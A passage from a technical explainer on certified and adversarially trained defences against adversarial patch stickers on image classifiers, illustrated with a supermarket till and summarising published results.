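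Despite the small improvements in the last column, these defences can make detection worse on clean pictures. With DisPatch, average recall, which measures how many of the real objects a detector finds, fell from 71.8% to 70.5%. ASD did no harm on pictures of pedestrians, but on COCO, which has many kinds of objects, it lowered a stricter precision score from 37.4 to 34.9.

Average accuracy can also stay high when a defence causes many errors on one product. If netted oranges make up 2% of the till's pictures and the defence causes every one of them to be misclassified, overall accuracy falls by at most two percentage points. The chain should run its stored clean pictures through the defence and count the errors separately for each product, including anything with a patterned wrapper.

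## Certifying predictions by masking the image

Testing a patch detector shows only how it handles the patches in the test, whereas a certificate is a proof that also covers patches nobody has made yet. It guarantees that no patch within stated limits, whatever its pattern, can change the system's answer for one clean picture whose correct label is known.

Let x be the clean picture, y its correct label, and D the classifier together with its defence. A(x) is the set of all pictures that match x everywhere outside one permitted patch. The certificate states that

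D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x).

Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the model, the defence and the image, so evaluators don't need to test adaptive attacks one by one. If certified accuracy is 62.1%, no attacker who stays within the limits can push accuracy on those test images below 62.1%. The other 37.9% lack a proof but aren't necessarily vulnerable.

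### The limits on the patch

Most published figures are for one square patch that covers up to 2% of the image and can be anywhere in it. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that is 32 by 32 pixels. The supermarket's 5 cm sticker is 28 pixels wide, but it fits within this limit only if it is close to upright, because the masks in these defences are upright squares. A sticker turned by more than about 9 degrees needs a mask wider than 32 pixels, and one turned by 45 degrees needs a mask 40 pixels wide, so the chain should certify for at least 40 pixels.

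The proof also assumes that the pixels outside the patch stay unchanged, which may not hold with a real camera. Automatic exposure may darken the whole picture in response to a bright sticker, while compression and resizing smear the sticker's edges into neighbouring pixels. Locking the till camera's exposure and allowing for a patch a few pixels wider should deal with most of this.

### Returning the right label or raising an alarm

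Certified recovery guarantees that the system returns the right label despite the patch. Certified detection guarantees only that the system raises an alarm if the patch causes a wrong label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a detection defence as a classifier with a warning function that runs on every incoming picture and a certification function that runs on labelled pictures before deployment.

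The usual warning rule uses a set of masks, blank squares placed so that every permitted patch lies completely under at least one of them. The till classifies one copy of the picture per mask and warns if any copy gets a different label from the unmasked picture. A clean picture of cherries is certified if all its masked copies are labelled "cherries". Suppose a sticker then changes the unmasked label to "onions". One of the masks hides the whole sticker, so that copy is identical to the clean picture under the same mask. The classifier therefore still labels that copy "cherries", and the till warns.

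If the model mislabels even one masked copy of a clean picture, the picture loses its certificate, because an attacker may then find a pattern that gives every copy the same wrong label. Zhou and colleagues also describe a case in which the model mislabels the clean picture but gives a warning. A patch can then remove the warning without correcting the label. Their defence, HiCert, warns about low-confidence copies as well, so it can certify a clean picture whose mislabelled copies all have low confidence. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, this reduces the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 9.1 points with an earlier method to 0.1, but it produces more warnings on clean pictures.

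Detection is easier to certify than recovery. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) tested Minority Reports, an early detection defence, on ImageNet with a 2% patch. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images, compared with about 62% for their own recovery method. But they point out that an attacker can still force an alarm every time.

### How PatchCleanser works

PatchCleanser works with any image classifier and needs no access to its internals. It starts by building the mask set. Let n be the width of the picture, p the width of the largest permitted patch and k the number of mask positions in each direction. The distance s between neighbouring masks and the mask width m are

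s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, s is 33 and m is 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, the last one shifted back to stay inside the picture. A patch that starts at pixel 32 or earlier fits under the first mask, which ends at pixel 63. A patch that starts at pixel 33 is too far right for that mask, but the next mask starts exactly there. Doing the same vertically gives 36 square masks, each of which hides about 8% of the picture, four times the area of the patch.

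The system then labels an incoming picture as follows:

1. It classifies 36 copies, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it notes the most common label. For each mask whose copy got a different label, it adds every mask in the set as a second mask and classifies the results.
3. If all the two-mask copies for one of these masks keep its one-mask label, it returns that label.
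4. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the most common label from step 1.

Suppose a shopper's sticker makes the classifier label 33 of the 36 masked copies "onions". Two copies, whose masks hide the whole sticker, are labelled "cherries", and one, whose mask hides only part of it, is labelled "tomatoes". Adding second masks to the "tomatoes" copy produces a disagreement, because one of them covers the sticker and changes the label to "cherries". Adding second masks to a "cherries" copy doesn't change the label, since the first mask already hides the sticker. The till therefore charges for cherries, even though most of the copies were first labelled "onions".

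The proof has one condition. On the clean picture, the classifier must give the correct label under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself, which amounts to a single mask. With 36 masks there are 630 different pairs, so certification means checking 630 + 36 = 666 maskings. If all 666 labels are correct, no permitted patch can make the procedure return a wrong label:

- Step 1 can't return one. At least one mask hides the patch, and that copy gets the correct label, so the copies can't all agree on a wrong one.
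- Step 3 can't return one either. Whatever the earlier mask was, one of the added masks hides the patch and produces the correct label, which breaks the agreement.
- That leaves step 4. If the most common label were wrong, the copy whose mask hides the patch would be in the minority. All its two-mask copies are correct, so step 3 would already have returned the correct label.

This proof does not depend on the patch's pattern or on how the attacker found it. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to multi-label classifiers, which can report both the banana and the toaster.

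### Accuracy and running time on ImageNet

Xiang and colleagues report these results for a vision transformer, with one square patch anywhere in the picture:

| Largest permitted patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.8% | None |
| 1% of the image | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. The best earlier defence with a recovery certificate had a clean accuracy of about 55% and certified 26.0% of images against a 2% patch. PatchCleanser guarantees the right answer on more images than the earlier defence classified correctly without an attack.

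The figures depend heavily on which classes the classifier has to distinguish. On Imagenette's ten easy classes, the same defence certified 96.4% of images against a 2% patch. A supermarket with 200 kinds of produce could get almost any figure between these results, and it has to run the 666 maskings on its own labelled pictures to measure it.

PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics card. A faster setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. When there are fewer masks, each has to be larger to leave no gaps. With four, the formula makes each mask 128 pixels wide, which hides a third of the picture, and two of them can hide most of it. A shopper would hardly mind waiting two-thirds of a second, but the processor inside a till may be much slower than the graphics card used in the test.

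### Limiting what each part of the network can see

A network builds its answer from features, each of which responds to some region of the picture. That region is the feature's receptive field. In most modern networks it grows to cover the whole picture, so a small patch can influence every feature. Several defences keep the receptive fields small instead. If each feature sees r pixels across and neighbouring features are s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most

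⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features in each direction. For a 32-pixel patch, a 17-pixel field and a spacing of 8 pixels, that is 6. The system then combines the features in a way that a few corrupted ones can't overturn, for example by a vote. This needs only one pass through the network, but a network that never sees more than a small piece of the picture at once is a worse classifier. PatchGuard, the 26.0% defence above, works this way.

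Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, have the classifier vote on one narrow vertical strip of the picture at a time, with everything else blank. The label with the most votes wins. A picture 224 pixels wide has 224 overlapping strips, counting those that wrap around from one edge to the other. A patch m pixels wide touches at most Δ = m + b − 1 strips of width b, so a 32-pixel patch touches at most 50 strips that are 19 pixels wide. Each of these could switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up and narrow the gap by two, so the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than 2Δ, or 100 votes in this case. If cherries lead onions by 170 to 40, the worst possible patch leaves them ahead by 120 to 90. A lead of 150 to 60 isn't enough, since the patch could turn it into 100 to 110.

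Levine and Feizi certified only 13.9% of ImageNet images against patches of 42 by 42 pixels, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, improved on these results considerably by using vision transformers, which can skip the blank tiles. Their larger model certified 38.3% of images against a 2% patch, with a clean accuracy of 69.3%. It took 31.5 seconds to process 1,024 images. Strip voting with a ResNet-50 took 149.5 seconds, and the same transformer without a defence took less than a second. When the défended transformer used only every tenth strip, it took 3.2 seconds and certified 36.9% of images.

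Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, combine small receptive fields with PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking. The early layers of the network have small receptive fields and run once per picture, so a patch corrupts only some of their features. PatchCURE then masks those features instead of the picture itself, and only the remaining layers have to run again for each mask. The later the split, the less work there is to repeat. The researchers measured all of the following on the same graphics card, with a 2% patch:

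| System | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer without a defence | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, split after the last layer | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, split halfway | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |

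PatchCleanser scores slightly lower here than in its own paper because this version was trained on less data. The fastest PatchCURE loses almost no speed but gives up 17 points of certified accuracy. The halfway split seems a poor choice if certified accuracy is the aim, because it is more than five times slower than the fastest version and certifies only 3.3 points more. A till handles one customer at a time, so there is little reason to trade certified accuracy for speed there. The trade might make sense on a central server that classifies pictures from all 2,000 tills.

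PatchCURE can also run the detection rule, in which case its fastest version certifies 64.7% of images at 197 images per second, compared with 74.3% at 2.5 per second for Minority Reports. Clean accuracy equals certified accuracy in both cases, because each system accepts only unanimous answers and raises an alarm whenever the answers differ, even on clean images.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, using a single round of masking, but its theorems don't guarantee that the system returns the correct label. They concern where to put the masks, and guarantee that at least a chosen number of them, six in the main tests, cover each possible patch. When the masked copies disagree, the system returns a label that appears exactly six times or, if there is none, the most common label. Suppose six masks hide the sticker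 and restore the correct label, "cherries", and a seventh hides enough of the sticker to do the same. If all the other copies are classified as "onions", no label appears exactly six times, and the system returns "onions". The 75.5% therefore isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. A single round may still take a lot of computation, since the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for this setting.

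### Traffic signs and the hidden symbol

PatchCleanser's condition is hard to meet when the evidence for a label is concentrated in one small area. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 43 types of German road sign, allowing one square patch covering 2.4% of the image. For the main classifier, a ResNet-50 with images of 128 by 128 pixels, the patch is 20 pixels wide. Six mask positions in each direction give 36 masks, each 38 pixels wide, which makes 666 single or paired maskings to check per sign.

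With normal training, the ResNet-50 classified 99.2% of clean signs correctly, but PatchCleanser could certify only 4.8% of them. To find out why, the researchers measured the errors of a smaller network under each mask separately. The error rate was about 3% with a mask at the border and between 50% and 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. The central masks hide the digits of a speed limit, and without the digits a 30 sign looks like a 50 or an 80. With the smaller network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

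The certificate requires all 666 labels to be correct, and 138 of the maskings include at least one of the four central masks. One wrong label among these 138 prevents certification. This can happen without an attack, because the defence itself hides the symbol when it checks for a possible patch. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since a real sticker could also cover the digits. But each mask has about 3.6 times the area of the patch, so it often hides digits that a sticker would leave partly visible. Using more, smaller masks would reduce the problem but increase the running time.

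Saxena and colleagues changed the training instead. They covered every training picture with two masks from the defence's own set. Half the time, they drew one of the two from the 16 inner positions, so that the network had more practice with a hidden centre. This kind of training doesn't use any adversarial patches. It also leaves the masks and the decision rule alone, so the proof still holds. The results for the ResNet-50 were:

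| Measure | Normal training | Training on masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without PatchCleanser | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean accuracy with PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy under patches without PatchCleanser | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy under patches with PatchCleanser | 74.6% | 85.7% |

With normal training, PatchCleanser made the classifier slightly less accurate under attack than no defence, because the masks caused more errors than they prevented. After training on masked images, it raised accuracy under attack by five points. This training also helped the smaller network, raising its certified predictions from 1.7% to 53.5%.

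The patches in the last two rows were fairly weak. The researchers optimised each one for a single picture, at a random position and against the undefended model, which still classified about three-quarters of the patched signs correctly. An attacker who designs the patch around PatchCleanser could push accuracy on these images below 85.7%, but not below 60.0%. For the normally trained network, the same reasoning places accuracy under such an attack between 4.8% and 74.6%, a range too wide to be of much use.

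The 4.8% may also understate PatchCleanser's performance in ordinary use, because its developers usually train the classifier on pictures with random blank squares, and the normally trained ResNet-50 was not trained this way. The study therefore shows that training with masks matters a great deal, but not how much the gain depends on using the defence's own masks. It covers 2,000 test images, digital patches and one training run per setting. It's also unclear what the network uses when the centre is hidden. It may recognise the edges of digits that stick out from under the mask, or it may rely on accidental features of this photograph collection that would not help on another road.

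Loose cherries spread across a tray should be easier to certify than a speed limit sign, but two varieties of apple that differ mainly around the stalk may not be. When the chain checks its 666 maskings, it should record errors by mask position as well as by product, since errors at one position can rule out certificates for an entire product.

### Certificates for incoming pictures

The certification procedure needs a clean picture and its correct label, which a till in use doesn't have. Even if 62.1% of the test pictures have a certificate, the till can't determine whether the picture it is classifying would have had one. PatchCleanser states explicitly that it doesn't aim to guarantee the answer for individual pictures in use.

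A deployed system can check the 666 maskings on each incoming picture by using the classifier's own answer in place of the unknown correct label, but this check always fails on a successfully attacked version of a certified picture. The classifier labels the unmasked picture "onions" and the copy whose mask hides the sticker "cherries", so the labels disagree. PatchCleanser still returns the correct label, "cherries", but without a proof that it is correct.

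Strip voting doesn't have this problem. If the winning label leads by more than 100 votes in the incoming picture, no single patch-sized change can alter the answer. Removing a sticker is such a change, so the picture would have received the same label without it. The drawback is that strip voting has lower clean accuracy.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, make the same argument work with masks. To certify a picture that may already contain a patch, the system has to withstand one more patch-sized change, and the result of that change may contain two patches. MRCert therefore places up to four masks at once. It chooses the label as follows:

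1. If every two-mask copy has the same label as the unmasked picture, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it looks for one mask whose label stays the same whichever two masks it adds, and returns that label.
3. If there is no such mask, it looks for two masks whose joint label survives any two more.
4. If that fails too, it returns the label of the unmasked picture.

Certifying a label requires one more mask than assigning it. In step 1, every copy with three masks must also get the same label as the unmasked picture. In step 2, some mask must give a label that stays the same when any three more masks are added. For a sticker on the cherries, that would be the mask that hides the sticker. MRCert doesn't certify labels from the last two steps.

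Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 random ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide, covering about 0.5% of the image. The attack fooled the underlying classifier on roughly 427 of them. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of those, or about 150 pictures. With 32-pixel patches, the attack fooled the classifier every time, and MRCert's rate fell to 24.8%. PatchCURE certified no correct labels in either test, as follows from the argument above. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert returned the right label less often than PatchCURE, on 49.0% of the pictures compared with 62.2%, but its certificates show which answers to trust.

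The 35.1% comes from one attack, which was designed without regard to MRCert's decision rule. For 38.7% of the full set of 50,000 clean ImageNet test pictures, MRCert guarantees both the right label and a certificate under any attack that adds one 16-pixel patch. For 32-pixel patches, which are closer to the supermarket's sticker, the figure is 15.6%.

A certificate from MRCert means that the clean picture would have received the same label. That label can still be wrong. If the classifier mistakes clean cherries for plums, MRCert can certify the label "plum". The certificate also assumes that the incoming picture contains at most one patch. With two patches, the incoming picture differs from the clean one by two changes, so the guarantee no longer applies.

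A missing certificate, however, is poor evidence of an attack. With the 16-pixel limit, MRCert gave the right label and a certificate to 57.8% of clean ImageNet pictures. At that rate, a till that called an assistant for every picture without a certificate could delay up to 42% of honest shoppers. Certification is also slow. There are 66,711 ways to place one to four masks from a set of 36, so Zhou and colleagues ran MRCert inside PatchCURE's network, where it repeats only the later layers. Certifying the 50,000 pictures still took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

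### What certificates offer against shared patches

A certificate doesn't depend on examples of known patches, so it covers patterns published later and generators that make a different pattern for every buyer. It also limits correlated failures, because if a certificate holds for an image, no patch within its limits can cause an error on that image, however many people print the same patch.

The guarantee also covers much stronger attackers, including one who computes a new patch for each picture and chooses the best position. Certified accuracy therefore probably understates how well a system would do against a sticker from the internet. At 62.1%, the certificate allows for up to 3,790 errors in 10,000 attempts, while the supermarket's earlier estimate for a public patch was 170 instances of the target label. The worst-case figure becomes useful once certified accuracy is high, as on Imagenette,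 where 96.4% allows for up to 360 errors. But shoppers choose what to put on the tray, so if images of cherries are rarely certified, a high average over all products doesn't protect the chain from people who want to underpay for cherries.

The guarantee holds only up to the size limit. If the chain certifies for 32 pixels and a shopper prints a 9 cm sticker, which is 50 pixels wide, the certificate does not cover it. PatchCleanser can allow for larger patches by using larger masks. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, this hardly affected clean accuracy, but certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the picture. A sensible limit for the chain is the size of the largest sticker that its staff would fail to notice.

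Whether a mask covers a patch depends on the patch's shape as well as its area. A long strip of tape can have a smaller area than the permitted square and still stick out from under every mask. PatchCleanser can cover all rectangles of up to 1% of the image by using masks of six different shapes. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, this gave a certified accuracy of 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for squares alone. Two separate stickers are even harder to defend against, because the system has to mask two places at once and certification requires checking up to four masks. Certified accuracy against two squares of 1% each was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% against one square of 2%.

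Masking cannot defend against whole adversarial garments, because a mask large enough to cover a patterned shirt also hides most of the person wearing it and leaves the classifier little to work with. When Xiang and colleagues allowed for a patch 192 pixels wide, covering about three-quarters of the picture, even clean accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 labels.

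## Training classifiers to resist patches

A defender can also change the classifier itself through adversarial training, which means training it on pictures that contain patches but carry the correct label. At the till, the retrained model classifies each picture once, as fast as before, whereas PatchCleanser has to classify at least 36 masked copies of it. But adversarial training provides no proof of robustness, so the robust accuracies below hold only for the attacks that the researchers tried.

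### The training objective

Let w be the classifier's weights, x a training picture with label y, and A(p, x, l) the same picture with patch p pasted at position l. The loss L is a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on clean pictures small. Adversarial training solves

min over w of E [ max over p and l of L(f(A(p, x, l); w), y) ],

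where E is the average over the training pictures. The inner maximum represents an attacker who computes the worst patch for each picture and puts it in the worst place. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, add the loss on clean pictures to this objective and make half of every training batch clean, so that the classifier stays accurate when there is no patch.

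Someone who makes a shared patch has a harder task, because one pattern has to work on every picture. The objective for that case has the maximum outside the average:

min over w of max over p of E [ L(f(A(p, x, l); w), y) ], with l drawn at random.

A single patch shared by all images can never do more damage on average than the worst patch chosen separately for each image. A classifier with a low average loss against the worst per-image patches therefore also has a low average loss against any shared patch.

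Nobody can solve either inner problem exactly, and even a good approximation takes a lot of computation because the worst patch changes whenever the weights do. Rao and colleagues trained on 50,000 small photographs in batches of 100, going through the collection 200 times, for a total of 100,000 weight updates. Their strongest test attacks took 1,000 steps, each of which runs the network forwards and backwards on the patched pictures. A search of that length at every update would take 100 million steps. They used 25 steps in training instead. Even then, a patched picture takes about 26 times as much computation as a clean one, not counting any search for the best position for the patch.

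Training takes the least compute when it skips the inner search and pastes in a fixed collection of published patches. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, warn that a model easily overfits such a collection, learning to resist those patches but no others. The alternatives are to generate new patches for each image during training, or to keep a pool of universal patches and update it as the model changes.

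### Fresh patches for each picture

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, split the inner search into two steps. They first slide a plain grey rectangle over the picture to find where it raises the loss most, then optimise the colours inside the rectangle there. On a picture 224 pixels wide, with the rectangle moving five pixels at a time, the first step alone takes almost 2,000 runs of the network. In a faster version, they use the gradient to pick 30 promising positions and try only those.

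This occlusion training was tested on a network that recognises ten people's faces, using digital patches made with the method of Brown and colleagues. The table gives the network's accuracy by patch size. "Faint changes" means training against small changes to every pixel.

| Share of the picture covered | Ordinary training | Training against faint changes | Occlusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
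| 0% | 99.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 97.8% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 28.9% | 97.2% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 81.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 19.0% | 24.2% |

The training rectangles covered about 10% of the picture. Protection extended to somewhat larger patches but collapsed as patch size increased further, so the supermarket should train with patches at least as large as the size limit it would choose for certificates.

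The shape of the patch mattered less. Wu and colleagues trained a road-sign classifier against single square patches, then attacked it with Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers, which are made up of several small rectangles. The classifier recognised 90.5% of the stop signs, compared with 25% after ordinary training, although the test had only 40 signs.

Rao and colleagues search for the position and the pattern together. After each change to the colours, they try moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keep the move that raises the loss most. A cheaper version tries one random direction. They trained classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on German road signs. The patches covered 6.25% of the picture. The table shows robust accuracy against an attacker who makes a new patch for each picture and uses the full position search:

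| Patches used in training | CIFAR10 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Random colours, random positions | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| Optimised, one fixed position | 14.9% | 6.1% |
| Optimised, random positions | 36.7% | 83.6% |
| Optimised, search in one random direction | 37.2% | 89.6% |
| Optimised, search in all four directions | 54.9% | 89.4% |

Training with the patch at one fixed position gives little protection when the patch appears elsewhere. A road-sign classifier trained this way scored 97.0% when the test patch was in the same place and 14.4% when it was somewhere else. The evidence is mixed on whether searching for positions is worth the computation. When Rao and colleagues gave every method the same number of forward passes, random positions did better than the full search on CIFAR10 (64.3% against 43.5%), but the one-direction search did better than random positions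 on road signs (89.6% against 80.0%).

These accuracies also depend on how many steps the attack runs. A CIFAR10 classifier trained with patches at random positions scored 83.2% against a 50-step attack but 42.8% against a 1,000-step attack.

Against a universal patch aimed at one CIFAR10 class, training with the full search raised accuracy from 25.2% to 90.9%. This fits the argument that a classifier trained against the stronger attacker also resists the weaker one. But Rao and colleagues never placed a patch over the centre of the picture, because covering the object lowered accuracy too much. A shopper can put the sticker on the cherries, so the chain's training has to include that position.

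### A changing pool of shared patches

Metzen and colleagues, at the engineering company Bosch, train directly against universal patches. Their method, meta adversarial training, relies on the fact that one update changes the model only slightly. A patch that was nearly the worst before the update is therefore still a good place to start afterwards. They used it on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel photographs with 200 labels, as follows:

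1. They start a pool of 1,000 patches, five for each label. Each patch begins as a shrunken training photograph of its target label.
2. For each training picture, they draw five patches from the pool and choose the one that raises the loss most.
3. They improve that patch with five gradient steps on the picture, then train the classifier on the result.
4. They move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved version.

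The small move in step 4 keeps the stored patch from fitting one picture too closely. The separate targets keep the pool varied. Without them, the patches may all exploit the same weakness.

The researchers tested each trained classifier by making new universal patches against it. Some attacks started from random noise, some from a photograph, and some from patches that had worked earlier in training. Others removed fine detail from the patch. The patches covered 14% of the image.

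| Training | No patch | Patch begun from noise | Patch begun from a photograph | Patch without fine detail | Worst of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Fresh patches for each picture | 57% | 6% | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| One slowly changing patch | 49% | 41% | 9% | 15% | 9% |
| Pool of 1,000, begun from noise | 58% | 56% | 32% | 26% | 23% |
| Pool of 1,000, begun from photographs | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% | 53% |

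The second row seems to contradict Rao and colleagues, whose fresh patches did protect against a universal one. The number of steps probably explains much of the difference. Metzen and colleagues gave each fresh patch five steps from a random start, compared with 25 for Rao and colleagues, and argue that a search without a good starting point needs far more than five. Their patches were also more than twice as large relative to the picture.

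The third and fourth rows matter most for shared patches. The model trained on one changing patch looks fairly robust when the tester's patch starts from noise, as it did in training, but its accuracy falls to 9% when the tester starts from a photograph. Someone making a sticker for the tills might well start that way, with a picture of an onion. Training on a pool of 1,000 patches leaves the same weakness if they all begin as noise.

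The best classifier also scored 56.9% against a random-search attack that uses no gradients, compared with 4.8% after ordinary training. This is a useful check because a defence can appear strong merely by making gradients uninformative. All these attackers had access to the finished model, so a patch from the internet would probably be less effective. Metzen and colleagues show a few patches made for other models that failed against theirs, but they don't report how often such patches fail.

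### The cost in clean accuracy and computation

Training against patches often reduces clean accuracy only slightly or not at all. With the full position search, clean accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.2% on CIFAR10 and stayed at 97.3% on road signs. Metzen and colleagues gained four points of clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, where the ordinary model was overfitting. When they used the same method against faint changes to the whole picture, clean accuracy fell from 55% to 48%. Rao and colleagues suggest that pictures with patches look so different from clean ones that learning to handle them barely affects accuracy on the clean ones.

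Road signs in the study by Wu and colleagues are the exception, because occlusion training lowered clean accuracy on them from 98.7% to 92.5%, or to 95.8% with the faster position search. Wu and colleagues let their rectangles cover the middle of the sign, while Rao and colleagues kept the middle clear, which may explain why only Wu and colleagues found a loss. Clean accuracy could also fall for apples that differ mainly around the stalk, if the rectangles cover that area.

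Computation is the larger drawback. Meta adversarial training took about two days on one graphics card, compared with 11 hours for ordinary training. Maintaining the pool took only about an hour of that, and the rest was the usual time for adversarial training. The chain needs this extra time whenever it retrains the classifier, but the classifier runs no slower at the tills.

### Robust models made for other purposes

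Instead of training its own model, the chain could download one already trained against faint changes. Such a model resists changes of up to, say, 8 brightness levels out of 255 at every pixel, but a patch changes the pixels it covers by much more than that.

The weighted sum from the first section suggests why some protection may carry over anyway. If a patch covers 5% of the picture and shifts its pixels by half the brightness range on average, the average shift over the whole picture is 2.5% of the range. A faint change of 8 levels everywhere shifts it by 3.1%, so the two could move a simple score by similar amounts. A patch covering 20% could move the score about three times as far as the faint change. Real networks are not simple sums, so this is only a rough guide.

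In the ImageNet-Patch tests by Pintor and colleagues, such models lost accuracy but almost never gave the attacker's label. The target label was among their top five answers on at most 2.6% of pictures, compared with 32.6% for GoogLeNet. The patches therefore hardly pushed these models towards the target, and much of the lost accuracy may come just from the patch covering part of the picture. At the supermarket, such a model would make it hard for a sticker to get cherries labelled "onions", but the sticker could still get them labelled as some other cheap item.

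The face-recognition table above shows that training against faint changes left the network much more vulnerable to a 5% patch than ordinary training did. On road signs, the same study found that training against faint changes improved the result from 75.9% to 86.9%. In both cases, the training did make the models resist the faint changes.

A model trained to resist patches may stop many patterns already in circulation and still be easy to fool with a new one made to fool it. Zhang and colleagues tested an object detector from earlier work that had been trained this way. It scored 99.0 and 100 on videos of two adversarial garments designed without regard to it. When the researchers optimised the same two types of pattern against that detector, in computer-rendered scenes, its scores fell to 29.1 and 39.6.

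More training data helps less than it first appears to. Pintor and colleagues found that models trained on very large datasets were the most accurate on patched images, but mainly because they were already more accurate on clean ones. Routinely varying the training images, such as by distorting them, did not generally help either. Three models trained this way lost between 14 and 38 points of accuracy when patches were applied.

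Newer architectures do much better on these patches. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, the accuracy of two transformers fell only slightly, from 85.1% to 82.7% for ViT-B/16 and from 85.7% to 83.7% for Swin-Tiny, while ResNet-50 fell from 82.7% to 60.9%. Size doesn't explain the gap, because Swin-Tiny is about as large as ResNet-50. The transformers may have done well only because they are so unlike the three old networks used to make the patches.

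The attacks that Cools and colleagues optimised directly against transformers support that explanation. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases even against DINOv3, the newest model tested. Cools and colleagues attribute the differences between their four models to larger and more varied training data, but the models' training methods also differ.

Another approach is to build the defence into the architecture. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) gives a vision transformer a filter that suppresses regions that look corrupted. The model's accuracy was 79.8% on clean ImageNet pictures and 46.3% on pictures with four patches, each covering 1% of the picture.

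### Whether known patches protect against new ones

A chain that trains its classifier on every patch it can download will probably stop people who print those files. This helps because most users of a shared patch cannot make another. However, a recent study of object detectors suggests that the same training may not stop new patches.

*IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster way to produce a large and varied set of training patches. Ordinary optimisation over the whole picture collection took 49.4 hours for a single patch. The paper's method, incremental patch generation, optimises a patch on a random subset of about 550 pictures, saves the result, then draws a new subset and continues from the saved patch. This produced 25 patches in 112.6 hours, about 11 times as fast per patch. The patches were slightly weaker, hiding 60.0% of objects on average, compared with 66.9% for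 the patch optimised on the whole collection.

The researchers then retrained the detector YOLOv5 on a mixture of clean pictures and pictures with 50 such patches. The table shows the share of objects that the detector missed:

| What covered part of the picture | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 52.5% | 17.8% |
| Patches used in the retraining | 62.1% | 16.2% |
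| New patches made against the retrained detector | Not applicable | 58.8% |

Retraining removed about three-quarters of the misses caused by known patches, and the noise results show that the detector became much better at coping with a covered area. However, an attacker could undo almost all of this improvement by making a new patch, since the detector missed nearly as many objects with new patches as it had before retraining. Mean average precision on clean pictures barely changed, falling from 65.8 to 65.5.

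Lee and colleagues conclude that their training significantly improves the model's inherent robustness. A drop from 62.1% to 58.8% is weak support for that.

The new patches came from an attacker with full access to the retrained detector, so a patch made for some other model might have done less harm. The result for known patches may be inflated. On a stricter precision score, the retrained detector got 75.5 on pictures with known patches and only 46.8 on clean pictures. Patches shouldn't make detection easier, so the test may have reused pictures from training.

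Research on patch detection supports the same conclusion under milder conditions. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, detectors trained on one of the ten ImageNet-Patch patterns were about 99% accurate on that pattern but only 76.9% accurate on the other nine, even with the best combination of network and classifier for each task. Accuracy fell this much even though the same people made all ten patterns, using the same method and surrogate models and varying mainly the target label.

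Training on ordinary image damage, such as blur, has a similar limit. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* that training on one type of damage helped on new pictures with that type but not on pictures with other types.

Both Wu and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues showed that training can protect a model against patches it has never seen. Both updated the training patches as the model changed, and the best pool of patches also started from varied photographs. A folder of downloaded patches has neither property, so the chain can use one mainly to supplement the patches it makes during training.

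### A held-out test by maker and method

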